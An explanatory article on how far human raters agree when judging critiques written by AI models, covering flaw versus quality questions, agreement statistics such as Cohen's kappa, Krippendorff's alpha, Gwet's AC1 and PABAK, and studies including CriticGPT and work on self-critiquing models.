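# How Far People Agree When They Judge Critiques Written by AI

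## What raters are asked about an AI-written critique

An AI-written critique is a text in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, points out problems in a piece of work. The work may be a computer program, a mathematical proof, a summary, an argument or a research paper, written by a person or another model. A critique usually makes several criticisms, each about one aspect of the work. Because some criticisms are false and others are true but pointless, researchers and AI companies ask people, called raters, to judge critiques before relying on them. Raters often disagree about the same critique, and how often they disagree depends a good deal on the question they are asked.

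*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes models that OpenAI trained to write critiques, mainly of summaries of short texts. In one example, the task was to summarize the setting of a story about a quiet king, and the answer placed it in a medieval kingdom. The passage ends with the words "Minecraft Steve", and the one-sentence critique pointed out that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. AI critiques now also reach people outside experiments. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the AAAI-26 conference ran AI reviewers on all 22,977 submissions to its main track.

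### Two critiques of one function

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), a study of OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT, uses the following Python function. It should return a list of n separate empty lists.

```
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

`[[]] * n` creates a single inner list and n references to it. शंतनू (2011), in *List behavior is different*, a message to Python's bug tracker, quotes an example from Python's documentation in which appending 3 to the first of three such lists makes it appear in all of them. A correct version, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, creates a new list each time.

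Suppose that two models each write a critique of this function.

- Critique A: "This makes n references to the same list, so appending to one appends to all. The function also crashes when n is 0."
- Critique B: "The name `n_lists` is not very descriptive. The function has no documentation."

The first sentence of A describes a serious bug. The second describes a hallucinated problem, meaning a fault that does not exist. The function correctly returns an empty list when given 0. Both sentences of B are nitpicks, meaning true criticisms of trivial things.

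McAleese and colleagues pose the question of which critique is better in general terms, and describe critiques like A as partly incorrect but arguably more useful. A programmer who has to release the code will probably prefer A, because the bug could waste hours and testing the claim about 0 takes seconds. A teacher choosing critiques to show to beginners may prefer B, because beginners cannot tell which half of A to believe. Neither has misread anything, and they will give the same answers if asked whether the bug exists, which critique caught it and whether the function crashes at 0.

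The programmer and the teacher disagree because they penalize false claims differently. Suppose a rater gives a critique *b* points for catching the serious bug, subtracts *f* for a false claim, and adds *t* for each nitpick, where *t* may be negative if nitpicks waste the reader's time. Critique A then scores *b* − *f* and critique B scores 2*t*, so the rater prefers A when *b* − *f* > 2*t*. The programmer's *f* is small, while the teacher's is larger than *b*. Running the code settles the factual questions about the two critiques, but it doesn't determine the value of *f*.

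Instructions can fix such weights in advance. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) rated critiques of arguments, many of them on philosophical topics, using a long rubric and scales from 0 to 1. Under the rubric, adding a seriously wrong claim to a good critique typically lowers its score for correctness but not its score for strength. A perfect refutation buried in unclear, error-laden text may earn an overall score of only 0.5, and a critique that poses no real problem for the argument earns 0. Applied to code, those rules would rank A above B, whatever the teacher's own view. McAleese and colleagues gave looser guidance, asking raters to favor critiques that are accurate, comprehensive and concise, and that avoid nitpicks. Critique A is more comprehensive and B is more accurate, so a rater who follows that guidance still has to decide which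 quality matters more.

### Flaw questions and quality questions

A flaw question asks raters to judge a fact: whether the work has a particular flaw, whether the critique identifies it, or whether a criticism is true. A quality question asks them how good a criticism or a whole critique is.

The most basic question, asked before any critique, is whether a text has flaws at all. Saunders and colleagues asked people this about summaries, and counted a summary as flawless if the person could not write a critique of it. When researchers already know of a flaw, they can ask the narrower question of whether a critique identifies it, and the rater only has to compare the critique with a description of the flaw. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this in *SWR-Bench*, a test of tools that review changes to software. They listed problems that reviewers and developers had identified in each change,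 and raters decided whether the AI-written review had "hit" each one.

Judging whether a criticism is true takes more work without a reference to check against, because the rater has to go back to the code or the paper. Cooper and colleagues told raters to verify logical claims as far as practical, and to enter their own degree of belief for claims they could not check. The wording of a criticism can also leave its truth in doubt. One critique that McAleese and colleagues print for a list function warns that "if you edit any element, all lists will be mutated." That is right if editing means appending to an inner list, but replacing an inner list does not change the others, so a strict rater could call the warning half true.

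Of the questions about quality, the one about seriousness is the most factual. Saunders and colleagues offered four levels, from minor to critical, and meant each to be about twice as severe as the one before. Helpfulness is broader because it covers truth, seriousness, style and whatever else the rater cares about. The broadest question is a simple comparison. Zeng and colleagues gave three experts 1,000 pairs of code reviews and asked which review in each pair was better.

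| What the rater answers | Example | Form of answer | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work contain a flaw? | Saunders and colleagues | Yes or no | Flaw |
| Did the critique catch a known flaw? | McAleese and colleagues | 1 to 7 | Flaw |
| Is the criticism correct? | Kim and colleagues | Yes or no | Flaw |
| Did the critique miss anything severe? | McAleese and colleagues | 1 to 7 | Borderline |
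| Does the critique contain a nitpick? | McAleese and colleagues | 1 to 7 | Borderline |
| How significant is the criticism? | Kim and colleagues | Three levels | Quality |
| How good is the critique overall? | Cooper and colleagues | 0 to 1 | Quality |
| Which of two critiques is better? | Zeng and colleagues | Choice from a pair | Quality |

Raters using the CriticGPT form judged whether a critique was comprehensive by answering whether it had missed any "clear and severe problems". To answer, a rater has to find the problems in the code without a complete list and then decide which of them are severe. Two raters may differ because one overlooked a bug, or because both saw it and only one thought it severe, and their answers don't show which.

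Nitpicks cause a similar difficulty, because programmers do not agree on what the word covers. Google's guide for code reviewers defines a "nit" as a minor thing that the author of the code technically should fix. Conventional Comments, a standard set of labels for review comments, defines nitpicks as "trivial preference-based requests", a definition that *Code Reviews Comments* reproduces. It has a separate label, "polish", for improvements to something that is not necessarily wrong. The missing documentation in critique B is plausibly a nit under the first definition, but under the second it is one only if documentation is a matter of taste, which many teams would deny. Zeng and colleagues avoided the problem by sorting changes into categories and treating those that touched only formatting or documentation as trivial. Their documentation category includes the names of functions, so both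 points in B would count as trivial. This rule makes the rater's task nearly factual, but it also treats a code comment that could mislead the next programmer as trivial.

Some forms use a single question to ask both whether a flaw is real and whether the critique is good. Saunders and colleagues asked whether a critique was "valid and helpful", so a "no" could mean that the criticism was false or that it was true but unhelpful. They sometimes had raters separately mark critiques that were clearly helpful and not just nit-picky. Kim and colleagues counted a criticism as correct only if it was also clearly stated, so a scientist who agrees with a muddled criticism may mark it as incorrect.

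### Answer formats and raters

The answer scale affects what agreement means. On the CriticGPT form's factual questions, 4 out of 7 meant "I'm unsure", so a 5 and a 7 record the same verdict with different confidence. On the overall question, contractors used the same seven numbers to rate each critique from worst to best relative to the others on the screen. Each contractor saw four critiques of the same code together. McAleese and colleagues derived preferences between pairs from the scores, because people rate more consistently within one comparison than across separate ones.

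Kim and colleagues asked their questions in sequence. Scientists rated the significance of a criticism only if they had judged it correct, and rated its evidence only if they also judged it at least marginally significant. This spares them from rating the importance of a false claim. But when two scientists disagree about whether a criticism is correct, their significance ratings can't be compared, so figures for the later questions cover only criticisms that passed the earlier ones.

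A yes-or-no format can also produce disagreement between people who think alike. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a forced choice, where the rater picks one answer, with a format where the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. Two raters may both think that the missing documentation could fairly count as a nitpick or not. Under a forced choice, one may tick "yes" and the other "no", creating a recorded disagreement that would not appear if they could mark both answers or "maybe".

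Many raters are paid contractors. Those who judged CriticGPT's output came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Others are domain experts, such as the 45 scientists whom Kim and colleagues matched to papers in their own subfields. Sometimes researchers rate the critiques in their own study. Emery Cooper, the first author of the dataset on conceptual arguments, rated 946 of its 951 critiques. Such raters know what their rubric means because they wrote it, and they can spend hours discussing hard cases. High agreement among them is good evidence that careful people can apply the rubric, but weaker evidence that people outside the study would apply it the same way.

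### Why agreement matters, and how it differs from accuracy

Developers and researchers use these ratings to train critics, to evaluate automatic graders, and to support claims that AI critics beat human ones. OpenAI trained a second model to predict contractors' overall rankings and then trained CriticGPT to score well with it, so the contractors' preferences shaped the critic. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) scores language models by how far their ratings of 747 human-written critiques fall from those of a reference human rater. McAleese and colleagues report that contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. Kim and colleagues report that a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, against 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer.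 All of these uses are less reliable if a second group of raters would have answered differently.

Two raters can agree and both be wrong. Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, then asked others to criticize them. Unaided, these readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time. If two such readers worked independently, each with that chance on every summary, both would miss the flaw in 53% of cases and both would find it in 7%. They would agree about 61% of the time, and in nearly nine out of ten of those agreements both would be wrong. Real readers probably tend to miss the same difficult flaws, which would raise their agreement without making them more accurate.

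CriticGPT's developers found something similar in ChatGPT's training data. When a second contractor reviewed answers that a first had rated "flawless", the second gave a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. When CriticGPT had found a problem in such an answer and contractors could read its critique, they gave a substantially lower rating 24% of the time. Part of the gap may come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had found something, and readers can also be persuaded by a confident critique that they see a fault. But at least some of the original agreement probably came from two contractors missing the same problem.

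For a yes-or-no flaw question, agreement between raters limits how accurate they can be on average. If two raters agree on a share *a* of the items, their average accuracy lies between (1 − *a*)/2 and (1 + *a*)/2. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so low agreement proves that somebody is making mistakes. When they agree, both may be right or both wrong. With 80% agreement, their average accuracy could be anything from 10% to 90%, so their answers still have to be checked against the code, the source text or a known flaw.

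Quality questions often have no such check. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish three reasons why human ratings vary: raters interpret the task differently, their attention lapses, or they have to choose one answer when several seem reasonable. They count only the lapses as error. The programmer and the teacher could reread both critiques carefully and still disagree about which is better.

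## How agreement is calculated

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. With more than two raters, it is the average over all pairs. If two of three raters call a criticism correct and the third calls it incorrect, one of the three pairs agrees, so that criticism scores 1/3.

Raw agreement can be high for reasons that have little to do with judgment. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching page from the University of York, gives an invented example in which observer A answers "yes" on 20 of 100 items. Observers B and C each match A on 80 items, but C answers "no" every time. Most studies therefore also report a coefficient that corrects for chance. The common coefficients treat chance differently, and for the same ratings one can be close to 0 while another is close to 1.

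### Cohen's kappa

Suppose that two raters judge 100 criticisms from AI-written critiques.

| | Rater 2: correct | Rater 2: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: correct | 81 | 7 | 88 |
| Rater 1: incorrect | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 86%. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to compare such a figure with the agreement that the two raters would reach if their answers were unrelated. Each rater says "correct" 88% of the time. With unrelated answers, both would say "correct" on 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of the criticisms and both would say "incorrect" on 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%, which makes 78.9% in total. Kappa is the raw agreement above this chance level, divided by the most that it could be:

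κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is raw agreement and *p*ₑ is chance agreement, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.34. In the York example, the same formula gives a kappa of 0.37 for observers A and B, and 0 for A and C.

A sample of 100 criticisms gives only a rough estimate of kappa when so few of the answers are "incorrect". The York page gives the standard error of kappa as the square root of *p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ)/*n*, divided by (1 − *p*ₑ), where *n* is the number of items. For these raters the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.66.

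### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa treats all disagreements as equally bad. That suits yes-or-no questions, but on an ordered scale, such as the three levels of significance that Kim and colleagues used, a split between "significant" and "not significant" is worse than a split between neighboring levels. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives each kind of disagreement a weight *w*:

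κ_w = 1 − Σ*wp* / Σ*we*

For each combination of two answers, *p* is the share of items on which it occurred and *e* is the share expected if the answers were unrelated. A linear weight is the number of steps between the two answers. A quadratic weight is the square of that number, so a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

The choice of weights can change kappa a lot. In one of the York page's examples, a general practitioner and a health visitor each rated the physical health of 366 patients on a four-level scale. Kappa is 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. Cohen recommended that a committee of experts choose the weights, but the page's author suspects that most people use their software's default weights. A published weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the researchers state the weights.

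Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, works for any number of raters and for ordered scales, and copes with missing ratings. It compares observed disagreement *D*ₒ with expected disagreement *D*ₑ:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

To find *D*ₑ, one pools every rater's answers and calculates how often two answers drawn at random would differ. In the worked example, the pool has 176 answers of "correct" and 24 of "incorrect", so two random draws differ with probability 2 × 176 × 24 / (200 × 199), or 0.212. The raters actually disagreed on 0.14 of the criticisms, so alpha is 1 − 0.14/0.212, again about 0.34. On numerical scales, alpha usually uses the squared difference between two ratings, so small differences lower it only slightly.

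For scores on a continuous scale, *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) points to a different measure, the concordance correlation coefficient, which measures how far the pairs of scores fall from the line on which both raters give the same score. A simple correlation would not detect that one rater always scores 0.2 higher than the other.

### The prevalence effect

Now suppose the two raters judge another 100 criticisms, about half of them false. Both say "correct" on 43, and both say "incorrect" on 43. They disagree on the other 14, with each rater saying "correct" on 7 of them. Raw agreement is still 86%, but each rater now gives each answer half the time, so chance agreement is only 50%. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.72, more than twice its earlier value.

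When one answer is much more common than the other, kappa falls even if raw agreement stays the same. This is called the prevalence effect. The raters disagree on 14 criticisms in both samples. If their answers were unrelated, they would disagree on about 21 in the lopsided sample and 50 in the balanced one. Fourteen is two-thirds of 21 but little more than a quarter of 50, so kappa is lower in the lopsided sample.

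A low kappa therefore doesn't always mean worse raters. If two raters each judge 92.4% of true criticisms and 92.4% of false ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 86% of criticisms, however many are true. But their kappa under the York page's formula is 0.72 when half the criticisms are true, 0.33 when 95% are true and 0.09 when 99% are.

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti made the problem widely known in 1990 with a pair of papers titled *High agreement but low kappa*. They also described a second oddity, that kappa can rise when one rater is systematically harsher. If Rater 2 says "incorrect" in all 14 disagreements of the lopsided sample, kappa rises from 0.34 to 0.37. Alpha stays at 0.34 because it pools the answers regardless of who gave them.

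Their remedy was to report agreement separately for each answer. Agreement on "incorrect" is twice the number of criticisms that both raters called incorrect, divided by the total number of times the two raters gave that answer. In the lopsided sample this is 10/24, or 42%, compared with 92% for "correct". In the balanced sample both figures are 86%. For judging whether people recognize a hallucinated problem, the 42% is probably the most useful number in the example, because it shows that when one rater calls a criticism incorrect, the other usually doesn't.

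### PABAK and AC1

Other statisticians looked for a single coefficient that stays high when raters rarely disagree. The simplest is the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. For yes-or-no answers it is twice the raw agreement minus one:

PABAK = 2*p*ₒ − 1

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) uses the kappa formula with chance agreement fixed at 50%, whatever answers the raters favor. It depends only on raw agreement, so it is 0.72 in both samples, where raters agreed 86% of the time. Reporting PABAK alongside raw agreement therefore adds no information.

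The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which he sets out in detail in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008). He starts from the idea that agreement by chance can happen only when at least one rater is guessing, and that raters guess on only some of the items. When somebody guesses between two answers, the raters agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often they guess, so Gwet estimates it from the mix of answers. If π is the average share of "correct" answers, his estimate is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they are all the same. Half of that is the chance agreement:

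AC1 = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), with *p*ₑ = 2π(1 − π)

In the lopsided sample, *p*ₑ is 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.21, and AC1 is 0.82. In the balanced sample, *p*ₑ is 0.5, and AC1 equals both kappa and PABAK.

| Both "correct" | Both "incorrect" | Split | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 5 | 7 and 7 | 86% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 81 | 5 | 14 and 0 | 86% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
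| 43 | 43 | 7 and 7 | 86% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

### A real case: 92.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.067

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that carry out scientific tasks, such as identifying an unknown compound. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the steps in records of the agents' reasoning, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence, and marked the links between steps. Three experts then checked the labels and links in 25 of the 626 records. The experts judged annotations rather than critiques, but their task closely resembled deciding whether a criticism is correct.

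The experts agreed in 92.6% of 2,492 pairwise comparisons. PABAK was 0.853 and kappa was 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues say kappa was low because the experts accepted almost everything, and they rely on PABAK to conclude that disagreements were rare.

Disagreements were rare. Two of the experts agreed on 98.8% of the 415 step labels that both had checked, but their kappa was −0.006. These figures are only possible if one expert rejected two labels, the other rejected three, and they never rejected the same one. Someone who accepted all 415 labels without reading them would have agreed with each expert more often than the two experts agreed with each other.

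The 98.8% figure is reasonable evidence that these experts found the model's labels mostly acceptable. With only five rejections, neither that figure nor the kappa shows whether the experts can pick out the same bad labels.

### The dispute over the remedy

Gwet considers a similar table, in which two raters classify 125 people. Both choose "+" for 118 and they disagree on the other 7, splitting 5 and 2, so they never both choose "−". Raw agreement is 94.4%. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, while AC1 is 0.94. Gwet thinks these raters should be expected to have high reliability, which makes a negative coefficient counterintuitive. He attributes this to the way kappa and pi calculate chance agreement, which treats every answer as a possible guess, although most answers to clear cases are not guesses. On this view, raters can get a low kappa because of the sample they were given.

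He supports this with a simulation in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Simulated raters either know the right answer or flip a fair coin, and the "true" reliability is the agreement left after removing lucky matches. AC1 was within about 2% of this value on average, while kappa was 32% to 60% too low. A 2017 paper, *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, says it would always be appropriate to use AC1.

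Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object to AC1's formula for what Gwet calls chance agreement, 2π(1 − π). This is also the probability that two unrelated raters disagree when both use "correct" with frequency π. It shrinks as the sample becomes more lopsided, even though unrelated raters then agree more often. If two raters each independently call a random 90% of criticisms correct, they will agree on 82%, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78.

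In Vach and Gerke's most striking example, two raters each say "correct" on 90 of 100 items and never reject the same item. This is the least they could agree, given how often each rater uses each answer, yet AC1 is 0.76. Raw agreement is 80% and kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke also find Gwet's simulation unsurprising, because he takes the true value from the same model of guessing that he used to derive AC1.

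Krippendorff has likewise defended low coefficients in such cases, arguing that ratings with no variation give no evidence of reliability. Alpha is undefined when every answer is the same, because the expected disagreement is then zero.

For critiques written by AI, the critics of AC1 seem to have the stronger case. Incorrect criticisms are often the rare class, and the ones a developer most needs people to catch. Gwet's model also assumes that an unsure rater is equally likely to choose either label. But a rater who can't follow a fluent, confident criticism may well tend to accept it, and two such raters would produce a lopsided table with few disagreements. Under AC1, that lopsidedness would imply that they rarely guess.

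Researchers can't compare a kappa from a sample in which 95% of criticisms are true with one from a balanced sample, and a low kappa alone doesn't show that raters are careless. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by publishing the four counts, which let readers calculate any of these coefficients, or by including enough false criticisms in the sample to test whether raters recognize them.

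### The Landis and Koch labels

Many papers describe coefficients in words, using a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Values below 0 are "poor", 0.00 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and 0.81 to 1.00 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed patients with suspected multiple sclerosis. Kappa for the 149 patients in Winnipeg is 0.208, which falls between the ranges for "slight" and "fair".

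Others have since changed the labels. *Measurement in Health and Disease* calls everything below 0.20 "poor" and replaces "substantial" with "good". It also warns that how much agreement is enough depends on what the ratings are for. A kappa of 0.5 might be enough for comparing the averages of two AI critics over thousands of critiques, but would be worrying if a single rater's verdict decided whether a programmer saw a warning.

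The labels become more misleading when people apply them to other coefficients. Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, had pairs of raters diagnose personality disorders. One pair's diagnoses of one disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). Vach and Gerke and a review for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, both reject applying the labels to other coefficients. In the study of AI scientists, the same experts' answers would count as "almost perfect" by PABAK and "slight" by kappa.

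### Preferences between pairs, and ties

When raters compare two critiques, the usual measure is pairwise preference agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters prefer the same critique. Random guessing would give 50%. If the order of the critiques is random, raters should choose the first and the second about equally often, so there is no prevalence effect, and kappa, AC1 and PABAK have nearly the same value. For 68% agreement, that value is about 0.36.

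The choice of measure matters when comparing flaw questions with quality questions. Raters agree 86% of the time in the lopsided example, which asks whether criticisms are correct, and 68% of the time when asked which of two critiques is better. Kappa is nearly the same for both, at 0.34 for the flaw question and 0.36 for the quality question, but AC1 is much higher for the flaw question, at 0.82. A difference in raw agreement between the two kinds of question may come largely from how common one answer is.

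Ties also complicate the calculation. They are frequent when researchers derive preferences from scores, as McAleese and colleagues did, because a rater may give two critiques the same score. Suppose that at least one of two raters has a tie on 40% of the pairs, and that they agree on 80% of the remaining pairs. If the researchers break ties at random, the raters will match on half of the tied pairs on average, so their overall agreement will be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, or 68%. Even if they agreed on every untied pair, their overall agreement would be only 80%.

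Dropping the tied pairs would instead give 80% agreement from the same ratings. That figure covers only the pairs on which both raters had a preference, which are probably the easier ones. If "tie" counts as an answer and both raters chose it on 10% of all pairs, agreement is that 10% plus the 48% on which they had the same preference, or 58%. If ties were broken at random and the share of tied pairs, *t*, is reported, readers can calculate agreement on the remaining pairs by subtracting *t*/2 from the total agreement and dividing the result by 1 − *t*.

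### Questions with two answers and with three

The number of possible answers also affects raw agreement. Kim and colleagues asked raters a yes-or-no question about correctness and had them rate significance on three levels. Raters who chose evenly at random would agree half the time on correctness and a third of the time on significance. If each answer is equally common, 70% agreement means a kappa of 0.40 with two answers and 0.55 with three.

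Merging answer categories can raise the rate of agreement without anyone changing an answer. In a survey described on the York page, 94 schoolchildren answered a question about coughing twice, once on a form and once in an interview, with "yes", "no" or "don't know". The two answers matched for 73% of the children. Counting "no" and "don't know" as one answer raises this to 78% but lowers kappa from 0.41 to 0.39.

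Kappa is not always this stable. In the health ratings of 366 patients, merging the four levels into two raised kappa from 0.13 to 0.31, because most disagreements were between neighboring levels and merging removed many of them. A chance-corrected coefficient therefore removes only part of the difference between a two-answer and a three-answer question. Merging the three levels of significance into two before calculating agreement allows a fairer comparison with correctness, but the result may then depend on whether "marginally significant" is grouped with "significant" or with "not significant".

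## Paid contractors comparing critiques of summaries and code

OpenAI published studies in 2022 and 2024 in which paid contractors judged critiques written by its models. In the 2022 study, contractors comparing two critiques of a summary agreed about three-quarters of the time on which was better. In the 2024 study, contractors comparing critiques of code often disagreed on which was better, but they agreed much more on whether a critique had caught a bug that had been described to them.

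### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues paid fluent English speakers by the hour to write questions about short stories, Wikipedia pages and news articles, and to judge the summaries a model wrote in reply. They also showed a contractor a summary with 8 to 16 model-written critiques of it. The contractor marked each critique as helpful or unhelpful, then ranked the helpful ones. Most of these critiques made a single point, because the contractors who wrote the training examples had instructions not to combine unrelated issues.

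The researchers checked contractors' work partly by giving about 5% of tasks to ten people each and measuring how often their rankings matched. Among the paper's limitations, they report that contractors agreed on around 75% of comparisons between critiques, no more often than on comparisons between summaries. The agreement rates for critiques and summaries probably both come from these shared tasks.

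Agreement of 75% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5. If every pair has one critique that most contractors would prefer, and each contractor independently picks it with the same probability, that probability would have to be about 85% to produce 75% agreement. Two contractors would then both pick it on 73% of pairs and both pick the other critique on 2%.

In some pairs, probably neither critique was better. In one randomly chosen example from the paper, the model had written "principals" instead of "principles" in a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights. All five critiques were about that word. A contractor accepted the three that gave the right spelling and rejected the two that suggested adding a letter. Any ranking of the three accepted critiques would be arbitrary, and many such sets would pull agreement toward 50% even if every contractor read carefully. Contractors ranked only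 the helpful critiques, which probably lowered agreement too, since false critiques would have been easy to put last.

### Are critiques easier to judge than the work?

The 75% figure bears on a common plan for supervising AI. As models take on work that people can't check unaided, researchers hope that other models will point out the flaws and that people will judge those critiques. The plan depends on critiques being easier to judge than the work itself. Saunders and colleagues call this a key assumption and give the example that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. If critiques were easier to judge, one might expect contractors to agree about them more often than about summaries, but they did not.

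This is only weak evidence against the assumption. The summaries were easy to judge, taking contractors at most about ten minutes each, and Saunders and colleagues say this left little room for critiques to help. The comparison also tests a quality question, while the assumption is mostly about flaw questions. Two contractors may both confirm within seconds that a summary gives a wrong date and leaves out a minor character, but still disagree about which error is worse.

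A later study found that people agreed less about critiques than about revised answers. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, trained a critic by rewarding critiques that led another model to write better revised answers. Three PhD students then compared pairs of critiques, and pairs of answers revised using those critiques. The 200 test cases covered dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code in equal numbers.

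| Pair of students | Agreement on critiques | Agreement on revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 79.5% |
| B | 58.5% | 73.5% |
| C | 61.5% | 77% |

The students could also declare a tie. Ties can't explain the gap because they made up similar shares of the reported results, 29% for critiques and 28% for revised answers. If ties counted as a third answer and the order of each pair was random, chance agreement was about 34% in both cases. The average agreement rates would then give a kappa of about 0.41 for critiques and 0.65 for revised answers.

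Differences between the tasks probably explain part of this gap. A revised answer to a mathematics problem is usually right or wrong, so one answer is often clearly better. For each preference between critiques, the students chose a main reason from accuracy, thoroughness, clarity and constructive suggestions, and they may have weighed these qualities differently.

The students' preferences were also a poor guide to which critiques were useful. They preferred the new critic's critiques in 66% of cases and those of a much larger general-purpose model in 15.5%, a lead of 50.5 points. The new critic's lead was only 8.5 points against a critic that Yu and colleagues had trained on a language model's preferences between critiques. Yet answers revised using the new critic's critiques led by about 20 points in both comparisons. The model that wrote the revisions, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, was small even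 for its time, and a stronger one might have made better use of the critiques that people liked.

A study that measured accuracy provides better evidence for the assumption. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 people, most of whom had annotated data full-time, multiple-choice questions with known answers. Some people answered a question directly. Others first read two people's solutions, or those solutions and two critiques of them. On mathematics questions from China's college entrance exam, accuracy was 66% for direct answers, 83% for people who judged solutions and 91% for people who judged critiques. Two people who are each right on 91% of questions must give the same right answer on at least 81%, so accuracy this high also guarantees a good deal of agreement.

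But the people judging critiques had more material, including two solutions and two earlier verdicts. Wen and colleagues therefore compared their judgments with majority votes that took about the same total effort. On the five tests, their advantage over majority votes among people who had judged solutions was 0 to 4 percentage points. Each test had 64 questions, so 4 points is fewer than three questions.

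The gains were also uneven when AI models wrote the solutions and critiques. Wen and colleagues used harder mathematics questions and an English test, each with a small and a large model. In three of the four combinations of test and model, people who judged AI critiques were more accurate than people who judged AI solutions, by 2 to 8 points. In the fourth, they were 3 points less accurate. Judging critiques may be somewhat easier than judging the work, but these results don't show that it is much easier.

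### Summaries with a planted flaw

Saunders and colleagues had trouble showing that critiques helped people judge summaries, because there were no known answers to check the judgments against. In an early experiment, people compared two summaries with and without critiques, and the researchers treated the combined judgment of five people working without critiques as correct. Critiques written by people made individuals more accurate, but the gain from critiques written by models was too small to distinguish from noise, and the researchers abandoned the design.

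The results were clearer for the deliberately misleading summaries. Each contractor who planted a flaw also wrote the "intended" critique, the one a careful reader should come up with. Other contractors then critiqued the summary, either unaided or with a list of eight model-written critiques, with duplicates removed, that they could adopt with a click. The summary's writer then checked whether these contractors had found the intended flaw.

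Contractors with AI help found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so if the two groups' results were independent, the 18-point difference is about two and a half times its standard error.

People who see a list of criticisms might simply accept false ones. To test this, the writers of the summaries also judged whether each critique the contractors submitted was valid. They accepted a similar share from contractors with AI help (71%) and without it (73%). But contractors with help submitted more critiques, so the number of invalid ones still rose. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

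These percentages also give a rough idea of how often people agree that a criticism is valid. A contractor who submits a critique presumably believes it, and the authors rejected more than a quarter of those submitted. This isn't directly comparable with the 75% for rankings, because the sample leaves out every criticism that the contractors themselves rejected. The authors were also not neutral, since someone who has planted one flaw in a summary may resist being told that it has others.

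The check for the intended flaw is less prone to this problem, because the author only had to compare each critique with a description written in advance. But Saunders and colleagues don't report a second person's verdict on the same critiques, so their study doesn't measure agreement on this check.

### Inserting bugs into code

McAleese and colleagues planted flaws on a much larger scale to train and test CriticGPT. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into Python code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had found it during code review. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule.

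The researchers used code with a known bug because they expected contractors to have trouble judging critiques of ordinary code. Contractors might be unable to verify an obscure claim, might not notice a serious problem that a critique had missed, or might prefer a critique for its style. With a known bug, they could at least tell which critiques had caught it.

After inserting a bug, the same contractor filled in the rating form for four critiques. Three came from models, and the researchers assembled the fourth from the contractor's description of the bug. The form also included a question about concision. Contractors explained their ratings in writing, and more experienced colleagues reviewed a random selection of the tasks (a median of 14% per contractor).

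Contractors did not see who had written each critique, but they presumably recognized their own words. They typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally admitted that a model's critique was more helpful or more comprehensive. This bias affected the training data, but in the evaluations no contractor rated their own critique.

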